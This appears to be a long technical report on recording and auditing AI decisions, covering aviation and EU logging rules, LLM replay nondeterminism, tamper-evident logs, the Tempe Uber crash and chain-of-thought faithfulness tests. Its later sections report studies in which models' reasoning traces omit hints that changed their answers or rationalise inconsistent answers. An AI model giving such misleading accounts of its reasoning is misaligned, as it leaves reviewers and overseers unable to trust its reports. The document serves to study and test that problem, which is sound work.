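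In some decisions the reasons matter as well as the result. Doctors sometimes withdraw treatment because they consider it futile, and the family may suspect that the real reason is cost. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reports that poor transparency about the reason is a key contributor to disputes over these decisions. A black-box AI may therefore be a bad fit, although greater accuracy might offset this. A trial can measure how well the AI predicts survival, but it can't show the family whether treatment was withdrawn because of futility or cost.

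The time available for a decision determines who can use a record of it. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second, so nobody in it has time to read why it is about to brake. Records of such decisions can help developers before release and investigators after a crash, but protection on the road has to come from tested performance and safety monitors. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues more generally that human intervention gives little protection when operators lack the time, information or authority to act.

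When there is time for review, the reviewer may be able to check the answer without reading the reasoning. In *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, a reply to London, Chan (2023) would allow doctors to use a black box if they can independently confirm its accuracy, much as a writer uses a spellchecker. Otherwise, Chan would allow it only for patients in dire straits. Similarly, EASA may not require formal qualification for an AI tool that an aviation organisation uses if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs.

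A reasoning record is most useful when the answer is hard to check but the steps are easy to check. The crew of a damaged aircraft has no time to compare every airport within range, but it can check whether the AI used the right runway length, fuel and weather for the airport it suggests. By contrast, a pharmacist who has the patient's diagnosis, weight and creatinine clearance can work out the enoxaparin dose faster than they could read a page of reasoning.

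A simple guard can also reduce the need for a record, as in the approach Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. If the guard reliably blocks every dangerous dose, the pharmacist does not have to read the record to find them. Such guards are harder to build for cars, because they too usually need AI to perceive the road.

For the enoxaparin recommender, these considerations favour splitting the task. A rule engine can calculate the dose, and its derivation is a faithful record of the calculation. A language model may still be the best tool for finding the diagnosis and the latest kidney result in a long chart. The hospital can measure how often the model finds the right values and store the source of each one for the pharmacist. The model's reasoning trace may help with debugging, but the safety argument does not depend on it.

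### Eight requirements for a record

Other developers will rely on the record itself, for instance because they expect a reviewer to catch errors by reading it. That record must then meet the eight requirements below. The list combines requirements drawn from the recording and monitoring objectives in EASA's *Concept Paper* (Issue 02) with others based on the ways a record can mislead its reader. The last column gives the closest match among the paper's objectives for developers, authorities and investigators. EXP marks an objective on explainability, and MOC marks an anticipated means of compliance with it.

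| Requirement | Pass criterion | Sign of failure | Closest text in EASA's Issue 02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The record belongs to this decision and this system version | The record identifies one patient, one time and the exact version of every component | The version in the record was not in use that day | EXP-09 (data to explain behaviour afterwards) and CM-01 (change control) |
| 2. It includes every input that mattered | Changing anything outside the record leaves the decision the same | The dose changes when an unrecorded old order disappears from the chart | MOC EXP-09-2 and 09-4 (sequence of inputs and outputs) |
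| 3. Its premises are true and current | Each fact matches its source and is recent enough, and each rule matches the current label | The "current" clearance is nine months old | None in EXP-01 to EXP-09; EXP-05 covers only the range and distribution of inputs |
| 4. Each step follows | Anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion | Clearance is 25, so the patient gets two doses a day | None in EXP-01 to EXP-09 |
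| 5. The decision depended on the recorded steps | Changing a step changes the decision in the way the reasoning implies | The clearance in the record changes from 80 to 25 and the dose stays the same | EXP-03 asks for explanation methods but sets no pass mark |
| 6. Conditions lay inside the approved domain | The inputs fall within the declared limits, singly and in combination | A system approved for adults doses a child | EXP-05, with the result recorded under EXP-08 |
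| 7. The action matched the conclusion | The order carried out has the same drug, dose, frequency and timing | The record ends in one dose a day and the nurse gives two | MOC EXP-09-4 (outputs and interactions with the user) |
| 8. The conclusion meets the safety requirement | A check that does not use the record finds no breach of a safety limit | The reasoning is valid and the dose is above the maximum | EXP-06, in part (outputs within performance limits) |

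Requirement 1 comes first because a mix-up there makes every other check meaningless. A language model's version includes its weights, its instructions and the drug rules it can look up. If someone edits the instructions on Tuesday, Monday's test results may no longer apply, even though the model has the same name. This may be less of a problem in aviation. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that its proposed rules would bar AI from learning during operation and require updates to go through a controlled and documented process. The section on recording covers what a developer has to store.

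A log of everything the system received comes close to what EASA asks for, but it meets requirement 2 only weakly, because it does not separate the inputs that mattered from the rest of a 200-page chart. A useful record identifies the inputs that mattered. The developer must then show that the selection is right, which requires experiments that change some inputs and hold others fixed.

Requirement 3 gets harder to meet as the number of premises grows. According to Rudin, COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of the facts and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 facts will contain an error. At the same error rate, about 3% of enoxaparin records with three facts would contain one. A busy reviewer is also less likely to find a false premise in a long record, even though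 the record may look thorough.

The rules in a record need checking as much as the facts do. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that EASA's draft Issue 03 treats the correctness and completeness of the knowledge base as central to assurance for systems that reason from explicit knowledge. For the dose recommender, the knowledge base would include the label's rules and when each one applies. A later section explains how to check premises and steps against such rules.

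EASA's examples of explanation methods show why requirement 5 needs its own test. For networks that process images, the examples include saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the output. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same. Such a map shows which parts of the image mattered but not how the network used them. An applicant could document saliency maps under EXP-03 and still have no evidence that the network recognised a runway for a sensible reason. EASA calls its examples illustrative and expects research to produce better ones.

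Most of the other requirements can be checked for each decision as it happens, but developers will usually have to test requirement 5 on a sample, by altering steps and running the system again. The credibility of the 82-year-old woman's record then depends on how similar records behaved in those tests. This is reasonable if her case resembles those in the sample, so requirement 5 depends on requirement 6. The section on testing the written reasoning describes the experiments.

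Meeting requirement 6 takes more than a range check. EASA asks developers to monitor the distribution of the inputs as well as their range. A system might accept ages up to 100 and weights up to 150 kg, yet have no training data on anyone aged 95 who weighs 140 kg. The confidence score that EASA also requires, under EXP-04, may help identify such patients. But a wrong output can still get a high score, so the system's domain must be checked even when the score is high.

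Requirement 7 can fail without a fault in the AI. Suppose the record's conclusion is "60 mg once a day", but the pharmacist's screen has room only for "60 mg". The pharmacist assumes the usual two doses a day and approves that. To find this mistake, an investigator needs to know what was on the screen, and ECA and IFALPA ask for this kind of reconstruction. Delays and outdated readings can also invalidate the assumptions behind an action, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out. If a new kidney result arrives between the recommendation and the injection, the nurse may follow the order correctly and still give the wrong dose.

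A decision can cause harm even when its record meets the first seven requirements. The faulty hospital specification from the first section left out the lower dose for older patients with a certain heart attack, and it could produce a valid and faithful record for every such patient. The check under requirement 8 therefore has to come from a source independent of the specification, such as the drug's label. It also has to account for the danger of doing nothing. A robot that stops while carrying a load can hurt someone, and a safety check that blocks enoxaparin altogether leaves a woman with an acute clot untreated. The check should send the order to someone who can correct it quickly.

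### Whether any standard sets a pass mark for reasoning traces

Objectives EXP-01 to EXP-09 in EASA's Issue 02 require developers to identify who needs explanations, describe what those people need and document suitable methods. They do not set a threshold that a language model's reasoning trace must meet. EASA acknowledges that its learning assurance process may leave the inner design of a neural network insufficiently transparent, and calls explainability a key area of current research. Explanations for pilots and other users must meet further objectives for understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity.

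Issue 02 also leaves large language models to later issues. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft Issue 03 covers them but strictly limits how critical their function may be. EASA says in its 2026 overview that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context. This principle is sensible, but without a more specific criterion, no one can judge whether an applicant has met it.

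Outside aviation, some of the legal requirements from the previous section concern records but don't settle whether a trace is good enough. The AI Act's logging duty covers events, which a system can log without storing any reasoning. The FDA's exemption is for software whose basis a doctor can review, but an unfaithful trace would give the doctor the wrong basis to review.

A developer who wants a regulator to accept a trace as evidence will therefore probably have to propose a pass mark. For the dose recommender, the developer might propose changing the clearance from 35 to 25 in 1,000 test charts of patients with a clot, and requiring both the trace and the dose to change from twice to once a day in every chart. The developer should fix the number of charts and the tolerable number of failures before running the test, because failures are tempting to explain away afterwards.

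## Recording a decision so that it can be reconstructed

Nobody can check a decision against these eight requirements unless the system stored the right data when it made the decision. Regulators already ask for some of that data, or soon will, but mostly for the system's inputs and outputs. Developers therefore have to decide for themselves how much to record of the steps in between.

### Duties to keep records

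In aviation, EASA's Issue 02 calls for a system that can monitor whether its inputs are inside the approved domain (EXP-05), whether its outputs are within the expected performance limits (EXP-06) and whether its confidence in those outputs is high enough (EXP-07). Under EXP-08, developers add the results to the recorded data. The record of a runway detector might then show that visibility fell below the approved five kilometres and that the detector stopped detecting the runway eleven seconds later.

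Under EXP-09, developers should provide the means to record, and later retrieve, the data needed to explain the system's behaviour and its interactions with the user. An airline can use this data to monitor how safely its crews work with the AI, and the developer can use it to check whether conditions in service have drifted from those it assumed during design. Neither needs a crash-protected recorder, but accident investigators do if the AI is on board an aircraft. They must be able to put the inputs and outputs in chronological order and identify when cooperation between the AI and the crew broke down, which may require voice recordings or images of a workstation. The memory must keep its data for long periods without power, and the developer must supply tools that convert the data into a readable form. EASA notes that a separate recording system is often preferable, partly because a fault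 in the AI software is then less likely to stop the recording.

None of this explicitly includes the AI's internal reasoning. EXP-09 is broad enough to cover it, but the means of compliance that EASA anticipates mention only inputs, outputs and interactions with users. The omission matters less than it might seem for the neural networks in Issue 02, because investigators who have the exact inputs and a copy of the network can run it again and inspect every number inside it, although they may not be able to interpret those numbers.

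The EU AI Act is less specific. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists the relevant events as those that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, follow the product after it reaches the market, and monitor its operation. The Act specifies which fields to log only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, so the provider of a dose recommender has to work out which events count. According to the European Parliament's research service, the European standards that might help were still under development in October 2026, except the one on quality management. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, which is short for medicine, where a family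 may complain a year after a death.

The EU's Machinery Regulation comes closest to requiring a record of the reasoning itself. Its Annex III, as published on EUR-Lex, covers machines whose behaviour or logic is at least partly "self-evolving" and that operate with some autonomy, such as a warehouse robot that learns its routes. If software performs a safety function in such a machine, the manufacturer must make it possible to record data on the "safety related decision-making process" and keep the data for one year. Manufacturers must also log each version of the safety software and each intervention in it, and keep the log for five years after the upload. The regulation starts to apply on 20 January 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly.

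The passage doesn't define a decision-making process, so a manufacturer could plausibly argue that sensor readings and stop commands are enough. The records serve only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so the provision gives an injured worker no right to see them. Elsewhere, the annex states that such machines should, where relevant, communicate to operators what they are going to do and why, but it doesn't require anyone to compare that explanation with the recorded data.

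These duties will grow, because the Commission must now write requirements equivalent to the AI Act's high-risk rules into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The July 2026 amendment took machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk regime because the two laws overlapped, according to the recitals on EUR-Lex. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the amended wording, which includes the AI Act's articles on logging and on keeping logs.

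UN Regulation 157 requires a data recorder in cars with automated lane keeping, which steers and controls speed in one lane without the driver's constant attention. The recorder stores events such as activation, takeover requests, driver overrides and emergency manoeuvres, with the time of each. An investigator can use it to establish whether the person or the system was driving. The UN working group on these recorders had a wider aim. *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* (Doherty, 2021) describes data that can establish the cause of any crash as well as the status of the system and the driver. A list of events such as takeover requests will rarely establish why a car failed to brake for someone.

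Newer UN rules may narrow the gap. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations endorsed guidance on these recorders in June 2025 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)*, 2025). The working group has since moved the guidance into annexes of the UN's broader rules on automated driving, and Sweden has asked whether Regulation 157 will be changed to match (GlobalAutoRegs). TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* says that regulators increasingly expect a defined storage period, secure access in a standard format, and protection against tampering.

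| Rule | What the system must record | How long the data must last | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Issue 02, EXP-05 to EXP-09 | Inputs, outputs, monitoring results and interactions with users | No fixed period | Guidance, not binding |
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Events relevant to risks, modifications and monitoring | At least six months | Duties not yet in application |
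| Machinery Regulation, Annex III | Data on safety-related decisions; software versions and interventions | One year; five years | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| UN Regulation 157 | Changes of control, takeover requests, emergencies and failures | Depends on storage capacity; new entries replace the oldest | In force |

### What to store for each decision

A developer who meets the legal minimum may still be unable to reconstruct a decision. For the enoxaparin recommender, a useful record would have these fields:

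| Field | What to store | Example of an error it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Each value as the system received it, with times | The system used a kidney result from March in December |
| Model version | The exact weights, or the provider's dated version name, and the software and hardware that ran them | The provider replaced the model overnight |
| Prompt | The full instructions, including text that the user never sees | Someone deleted the line about kidney function |
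| Retrieved documents | The passages themselves | The system retrieved the dosing rule for heart attacks |
| Tool calls | Each request, the reply and any error message | The laboratory database did not respond, and the model guessed |
| Random choices | The seed and the sampling settings | An overdose appears in only a few of many replays |
| Output | The original text and what appeared on the screen | The words "once a day" did not fit |
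| Action | Who approved or changed the order, and each injection with its time | The nurse gave two doses a day |

An input often needs more than one timestamp. Suppose a nurse takes the woman's blood at 06:10, the recommender reads her chart at 07:40, and the laboratory enters the new clearance at 07:45. The model could not have used the new result, but if the record contains only the time of the blood sample, an investigator may conclude that the model failed to use a result that was an hour and a half old. The record therefore needs the time of measurement, the time of entry and the time at which the model read the value, and the computers that record these times need synchronised clocks.

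A link to a retrieved document is not enough either, because the document can change. If the manufacturer revises the enoxaparin label in February, an investigator who follows the link in March will read the revised label instead of the one the system retrieved.

Developers should also record the values that pass between components. In the split design from the previous section, if the rule engine receives only the diagnosis, weight and clearance, nothing else the language model considered can affect the dose. A log of those three values therefore shows what the dose was based on, whatever the model wrote in its reasoning trace.

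The trace belongs in the record too, but a hospital may not be able to get it. When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, it withheld the raw reasoning and showed users a summary. Anthropic's Claude 4 models, released in 2025, also returned summaries of longer reasoning, written by a separate model, although Anthropic offered some customers the full text. Summarizing may introduce further errors, such as leaving out a sentence in which the model confused two patients. A hospital that wants the original trace for investigations should ask for it in the purchase contract.

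It should also ask how long the provider will keep the model available. Providers retire old models, and even a perfect log is of limited use for replay if nobody can run the model. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, avoid both problems because the hospital can keep the weights and store all the text they produce.

### Why a replay can give a different answer

Using every field in the table, an investigator can rerun a rule engine and get the same dose, but rerunning a language model often gives a different one.

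A language model's output varies partly by design. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Developers can turn this off by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token. They can also fix the seed, the number that starts the random generator, so that it repeats the same draws, but neither step guarantees the same output.

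The remaining differences come from rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers for the sum of 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, then loses the second 4 in the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, it rounds 1008 to 1010. A language model performs billions of such additions for each token. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher, and all the later text then follows from a different token.

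The order of the additions changes because servers process many users' requests together. With more requests in the batch, the graphics chips may divide the additions differently, so the same chart can produce different answers depending on how busy the server is.

Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the team rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of the additions, all 1,000 responses were identical. The new routines were slower, and a smaller model took 42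 seconds for a test workload that had taken 26.

Both birthplaces are correct, but differences between runs can also make an answer wrong. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), Atil and colleagues ran five models ten times each on eight tasks, with settings that should have removed randomness, and found that accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. Models that write long reasoning traces have more opportunities to diverge. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Yuan and colleagues changed only the type and number of chips and the batch size. The accuracy of one small reasoning model varied by up to 9%, and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens.

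A single replay is therefore weak evidence. If the log contains a twice-daily overdose and the replay gives a once-daily dose, someone may have altered the log, or the two doses may have been nearly tied in the model's output. Investigators should run the same inputs many times. If 8 replays in 1,000 give the overdose, they have found a rare failure that a single replay would miss more than 99% of the time. If none do, they should look for a difference between the replay and the original, such as an unrecorded input or a changed model.

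A hospital that runs its own model can make replays exact if it accepts the loss of speed. It usually cannot do this with a shared commercial service, because the original batch contained other customers' requests, which the provider will not hand over. This is another reason to store the original output and the values that passed between components, and to treat replay as a supplement.

### Protecting the record and proving which model ran

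After an accident, the people who hold the log may have a reason to change it. Developers can make changes detectable with a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents. If someone changes the woman's clearance from 25 to 35, the hash changes completely.

A hash stored next to a record offers little protection, because anyone who edits the record can calculate a new hash. Developers can instead store each record's hash in the next record, so that if someone changes Monday's record, it no longer matches the hash in Tuesday's. They can also regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as the regulator. The hospital would then need the outsider's help to change Monday's record without being detected.

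A digital signature adds evidence of where a record came from. The recording system signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed it and that nobody has changed it since. Hashes and signatures can't reveal that an entry was false when the system wrote it, or that the system never logged an event. If the laboratory confused two blood samples, the record of the wrong clearance will still have a valid hash and signature.

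Signatures also don't prove that the provider ran the model it promised. A company could charge for a model that it had tested on 10,000 charts and secretly use a cheaper one at busy times. A cryptographic proof of inference lets the hospital detect such a switch. The provider first publishes a commitment, which fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each output, it supplies a proof that the output came from running those weights on this input. The hospital can check the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the calculation.

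Such proofs take a lot of computation to produce. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) produced one for a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes, so it would be easy to store. But a pharmacist is unlikely to wait 15 minutes for every recommendation, and many commercial models are probably far larger. The provider could produce the proofs later for a random sample of decisions, which would discourage substitution without delaying treatment. Some chips offer an alternative called attestation, which takes less computation. The chip signs a statement about the software it has loaded, but the hospital then has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

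A valid proof shows that a given model ran on a given input, but not that it reasoned well. If the model wrongly applies the heart attack dose to the woman's clot, the proof for that 45 mg injection is still valid. A proof can also cover a reasoning trace, showing that the model wrote it but not that the trace is faithful. Proofs of inference therefore help most with the requirement that a record belong to the right version of the system. They help only when the user has reason to distrust the provider, so a hospital that runs its own model would gain little from them.

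### What the logs showed about the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo SUV. Uber's software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in order to prevent others, reconstructed the last seconds largely from data that the car had recorded. This is a shortened version of the timeline in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

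| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
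| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; steering around her is no longer possible, and the software suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | The operator takes the steering wheel |

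The car detected her in plenty of time, but the software repeatedly failed to predict her path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her previous positions. When it classified her as "other", it treated her as stationary. When it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles normally do. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people who cross the road away from a crosswalk.

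Braking failed for a different reason. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so it had programmed a one-second delay in emergencies and relied on the operator to act. It had also limited how hard the software could brake. If braking within that limit could not prevent a collision, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

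The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the effect of these choices. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's braking limits, so a correct prediction then could still have prevented the crash. At 1.2 seconds, only about 22 metres remained, but the SUV could brake harder than Uber allowed. At the average deceleration Tempe police calculated for that road, it could stop in about 21 metres once the brakes were fully on. Immediate full braking might have brought it almost to a halt before it reached the pedestrian, but it hit her at about 39 mph.

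The most important data were the intermediate results. Investigators could see the problem because Uber's software stored the classifications, predicted paths and motion plans that its components passed to one another. A recorder limited to the events in UN Regulation 157 would have shown that the system was driving and that the operator took over just before impact. A log of the car's inputs and outputs would have contained sensor data and steering commands, but not the steps between them. A fault log would not have helped, because the software worked as Uber designed it and the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

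The log showed that the predicted path changed along with the classification, but investigators needed a description of the software's design to explain why. The timeline also does not show what in the sensor data made the software classify her as a vehicle at one moment and a bicycle at another. Finding that out would require examining the classifier itself.

The investigators depended on Uber for much of the evidence. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says the company supplied a summary of the relevant events and, on request, a playback of the sensor data. Nothing in the report suggests that Uber altered the evidence, but the case shows why EASA wants investigators to have their own access to tools for reading the data. The car's cameras provided only a partial check. The woman becomes visible in the video about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same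 time of night could see considerably further than the video suggested.

The log contained the software's decision to slow down, but because of a slight communication delay, it did not show whether the car had begun to slow before the operator took the wheel. Requirement 7 addresses this gap between recording a decision and confirming that it was carried out.

Stored inputs also let developers test a repair. Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a later version of its software, which kept an object's earlier positions when the classification changed and allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. According to Uber, this version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This test is good evidence that the changes fixed this failure, but much weaker evidence that the new software was safe in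 general, because Uber already knew which case the software had to pass.

The log could not have saved the woman, since nobody could have read it in the 5.6 seconds between detection and impact. It also did not contain the whole explanation. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a mobile phone, and that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed. The company had reduced the crew from two people to one, and had switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Investigators had to learn of decisions like these from interviews and company documents.

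Reviewing earlier recordings might have helped. Operators told investigators that during tests they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, so logs from previous trips may well have contained the same unstable classifications. Uber also had a camera pointed at the operator. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it had used such videos to catch 18 operators who broke its phone policy, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. On the night of the crash, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same road, 23.5 minutes before the car hit the pedestrian. Uber later installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and sends the supervisor a report.

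## Testing whether the written reasoning produced the decision

The Tempe log was useful because Uber's software planned its braking from the same classifications and predicted paths that it stored. A language model's reasoning trace isn't guaranteed to record what its decision was based on. The model can use the whole patient chart, as well as its own earlier text, to generate each word, so it can arrive at a dose in a way that the trace doesn't describe.

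Developers therefore need experiments to test whether the decision depended on the recorded steps (requirement 5). A hospital can run most of these experiments on a commercial model without access to its internals.

### Planting a cue

The simplest experiment is to add a cue that pushes the model towards a particular answer, as Zaman and Srivastava did with their hints. Suppose a developer has 1,000 test charts of patients with a clot and a creatinine clearance of 25, who should all get one injection a day. The developer runs the model on each chart, then adds an old order for two injections a day, written when the patient's kidneys were healthy, and runs it again. If the recommendation changes to two injections a day, the old order probably caused the change, and a faithful trace would include it.

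The faithfulness rate is the share of the changed answers whose traces report the cue's influence:

faithfulness rate = traces that report the influence ÷ answers that the cue changed

If the old order changes 200 of the 1,000 answers and the traces for 60 of those 200 mention its influence, the rate is 60 ÷ 200, or 30%. The calculation excludes the other 800 charts because the old order didn't visibly affect their answers. A supplier who counted them as faithful could advertise a rate of 860 ÷ 1,000, or 86%.

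The old order has also caused 200 overdoses, which is a serious defect whatever the traces contain. In 140 of those cases, a pharmacist reading the trace would find no sign of the cause.

The developer has to allow for chance, since a language model can give different answers to the same chart. Suppose a second run of the unaltered charts changes 20 answers to "twice a day". The cue then probably caused only about 180 of the 200 changes, and the rate is closer to 33%.

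The developer also needs a rule for what counts as a report. A trace that lists the old order among the patient's past drugs mentions the order but does not show that it determined the dose. Researchers often use a second language model or a search for key phrases to decide whether a trace qualifies. Both methods can make mistakes, so someone should read a sample of the traces.

A rate of 30% applies only to the planted influence that was tested. Other influences can give very different rates, so the figure does not mean that 30% of the system's everyday traces are faithful.

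### What cue tests have found

Turpin and colleagues applied this kind of test to chain-of-thought in 2023, using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they gave the model worked examples with the correct option always in the same position, then asked a question with the correct option in a different position. Cues like this lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The written reasoning contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers but, as Barez and colleagues recount, no mention of the pattern.

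Later researchers tested reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints to the answer into multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans used other cues and found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the ones it had used 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training. In *Lie to Me*, Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, some with harmful hints and some with helpful ones.

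| Test of DeepSeek-R1 | How often the trace mentioned the cue |
|---|---|
| Cornish and Rogers, harmful hints | 94.6% |
| Chua and Evans, cues in general-knowledge questions | 59% |
| Chen and colleagues, hints in multiple-choice questions | 39% |
| Cornish and Rogers, helpful hints | Under 2% |

A supplier's claim that its model is "59% faithful" means little without a description of the cues, because results for a single model vary this widely. The gap between harmful and helpful hints is also worrying for a hospital, because an old order looks like helpful information and so may be the kind of influence that traces tend to leave out.

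In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial models on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They added a line stating that a particular option was correct. When that option was wrong, ChatGPT-5 still chose it 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the wrong hint in 51% of cases, while the other two models almost never mentioned it. The 51% includes questions on which Claude rejected the hint, so it is not quite a faithfulness rate as defined above. All three models date from 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

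The ordering trick from 2023 barely worked on these models. Afolabi and colleagues gave them examples in which the correct option was always B, then asked questions where B was wrong. The models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. None of the explanations mentioned the pattern, but this is not evidence that they were unfaithful, because the pattern had almost no influence to report. A system can therefore look safe on a test with an outdated cue, even though the test has shown only that this cue no longer works.

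Planted hints are also artificial, since few real charts contain a line that gives away the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful traces without planting anything. They asked models pairs of yes-or-no questions that can't both be answered yes, such as whether A is larger than B and whether B is larger than A. If a model answers yes to both and gives a plausible argument each time, at least one of the arguments is probably a rationalisation. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, showed this pattern in 13% of pairs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on showed it in 0.04%.

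A developer could adapt this test for the dose recommender by asking it whether a patient should have one injection a day and, in a separate run, whether the same patient should have two. The test doesn't require known correct answers, so the developer can run it on any stored chart. However, the test will miss a model that is consistently wrong for the same hidden reason.

### Editing the trace

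Another way to test a trace is to change it before the model gives its answer. Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2023, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut traces short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased the text, then let the model continue from the altered version. For a patient with a clearance of 25, the edits might look like this:

| Edit | Result if the dose depends on the written steps | Other possible reason for a different result |
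|---|---|---|
| Delete everything after the patient's weight and ask for the dose | The dose is often wrong | The question is easy enough to answer without the missing steps |
| Change "clearance 25" to "clearance 52" and let the model continue | The model recommends two injections a day | The model looks at the chart again and corrects the figure |
| Reword every sentence and keep its meaning | The dose stays the same | The new wording changed the meaning slightly |

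If the model uses the chart to correct the false clearance, the patient gets the right dose, but a reviewer who relied on the trace would be checking a written figure that did not determine that dose.

Lanham and colleagues found that the trace affected the model's answers much more on some tasks than on others. The answer with a full trace differed from the answer without one less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems.

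*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests 16 frontier models with finer edits to their written reasoning. A sentence counted as necessary if removing it changed the answer, and as sufficient if the model could reach the answer from that sentence alone. The researchers also shuffled the order of the sentences. The tasks were school mathematics and judging whether a text was positive or negative. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the sentences were necessary. Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning depended more on their written reasoning, but a model that writes more does not always depend on it more. In Grok-4's reasoning mode, only 1.4% of the sentences were necessary for judging sentiment, fewer than in its ordinary mode.

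The paper calls reasoning with few necessary steps "decorative", which is a stronger claim than its numbers support. A step may look unnecessary even though the model used it. A trace can contain the same fact twice, so that removing either copy changes nothing. The network may also switch to another internal route when a step is removed, as it can when researchers suppress one of its routes.

Edits can also make a step seem to matter when it didn't. Barez and colleagues point out that deleting or rewording a step may leave text that the model would never have written itself. If its answer then changes, the step may have mattered, or the odd text may have confused the model. To tell which, a developer can make a similar edit to an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the patient's address. If the dose changes about as often as it did when the step was edited, the editing itself probably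 caused the change.

Some researchers change the model instead of the text. They make it unlearn a fact stated in one step of the reasoning, such as that weak kidneys clear enoxaparin slowly, and see whether the answer changes. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares this approach with tests that alter the text and finds the results related but asymmetric. It also warns that training a model to do better on one measure of faithfulness may not improve it on another. A supplier that has trained its model on the planted-cue test should therefore also have to report results from a test the model was not trained on.

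A hospital that sees only a summary of the trace cannot edit the original, which is another reason to negotiate access to the full text. The hospital can still run tests that change the chart, because it controls the chart.

### Changing a reason that the trace gives

If a trace gives a reason for the dose, a developer can change that reason in the chart and see whether the dose changes accordingly. *Position* (2026) sets out the general method. The researcher builds a new input that changes the factors identified as decisive in the trace, then checks whether the model's behaviour matches what its earlier reasoning implies.

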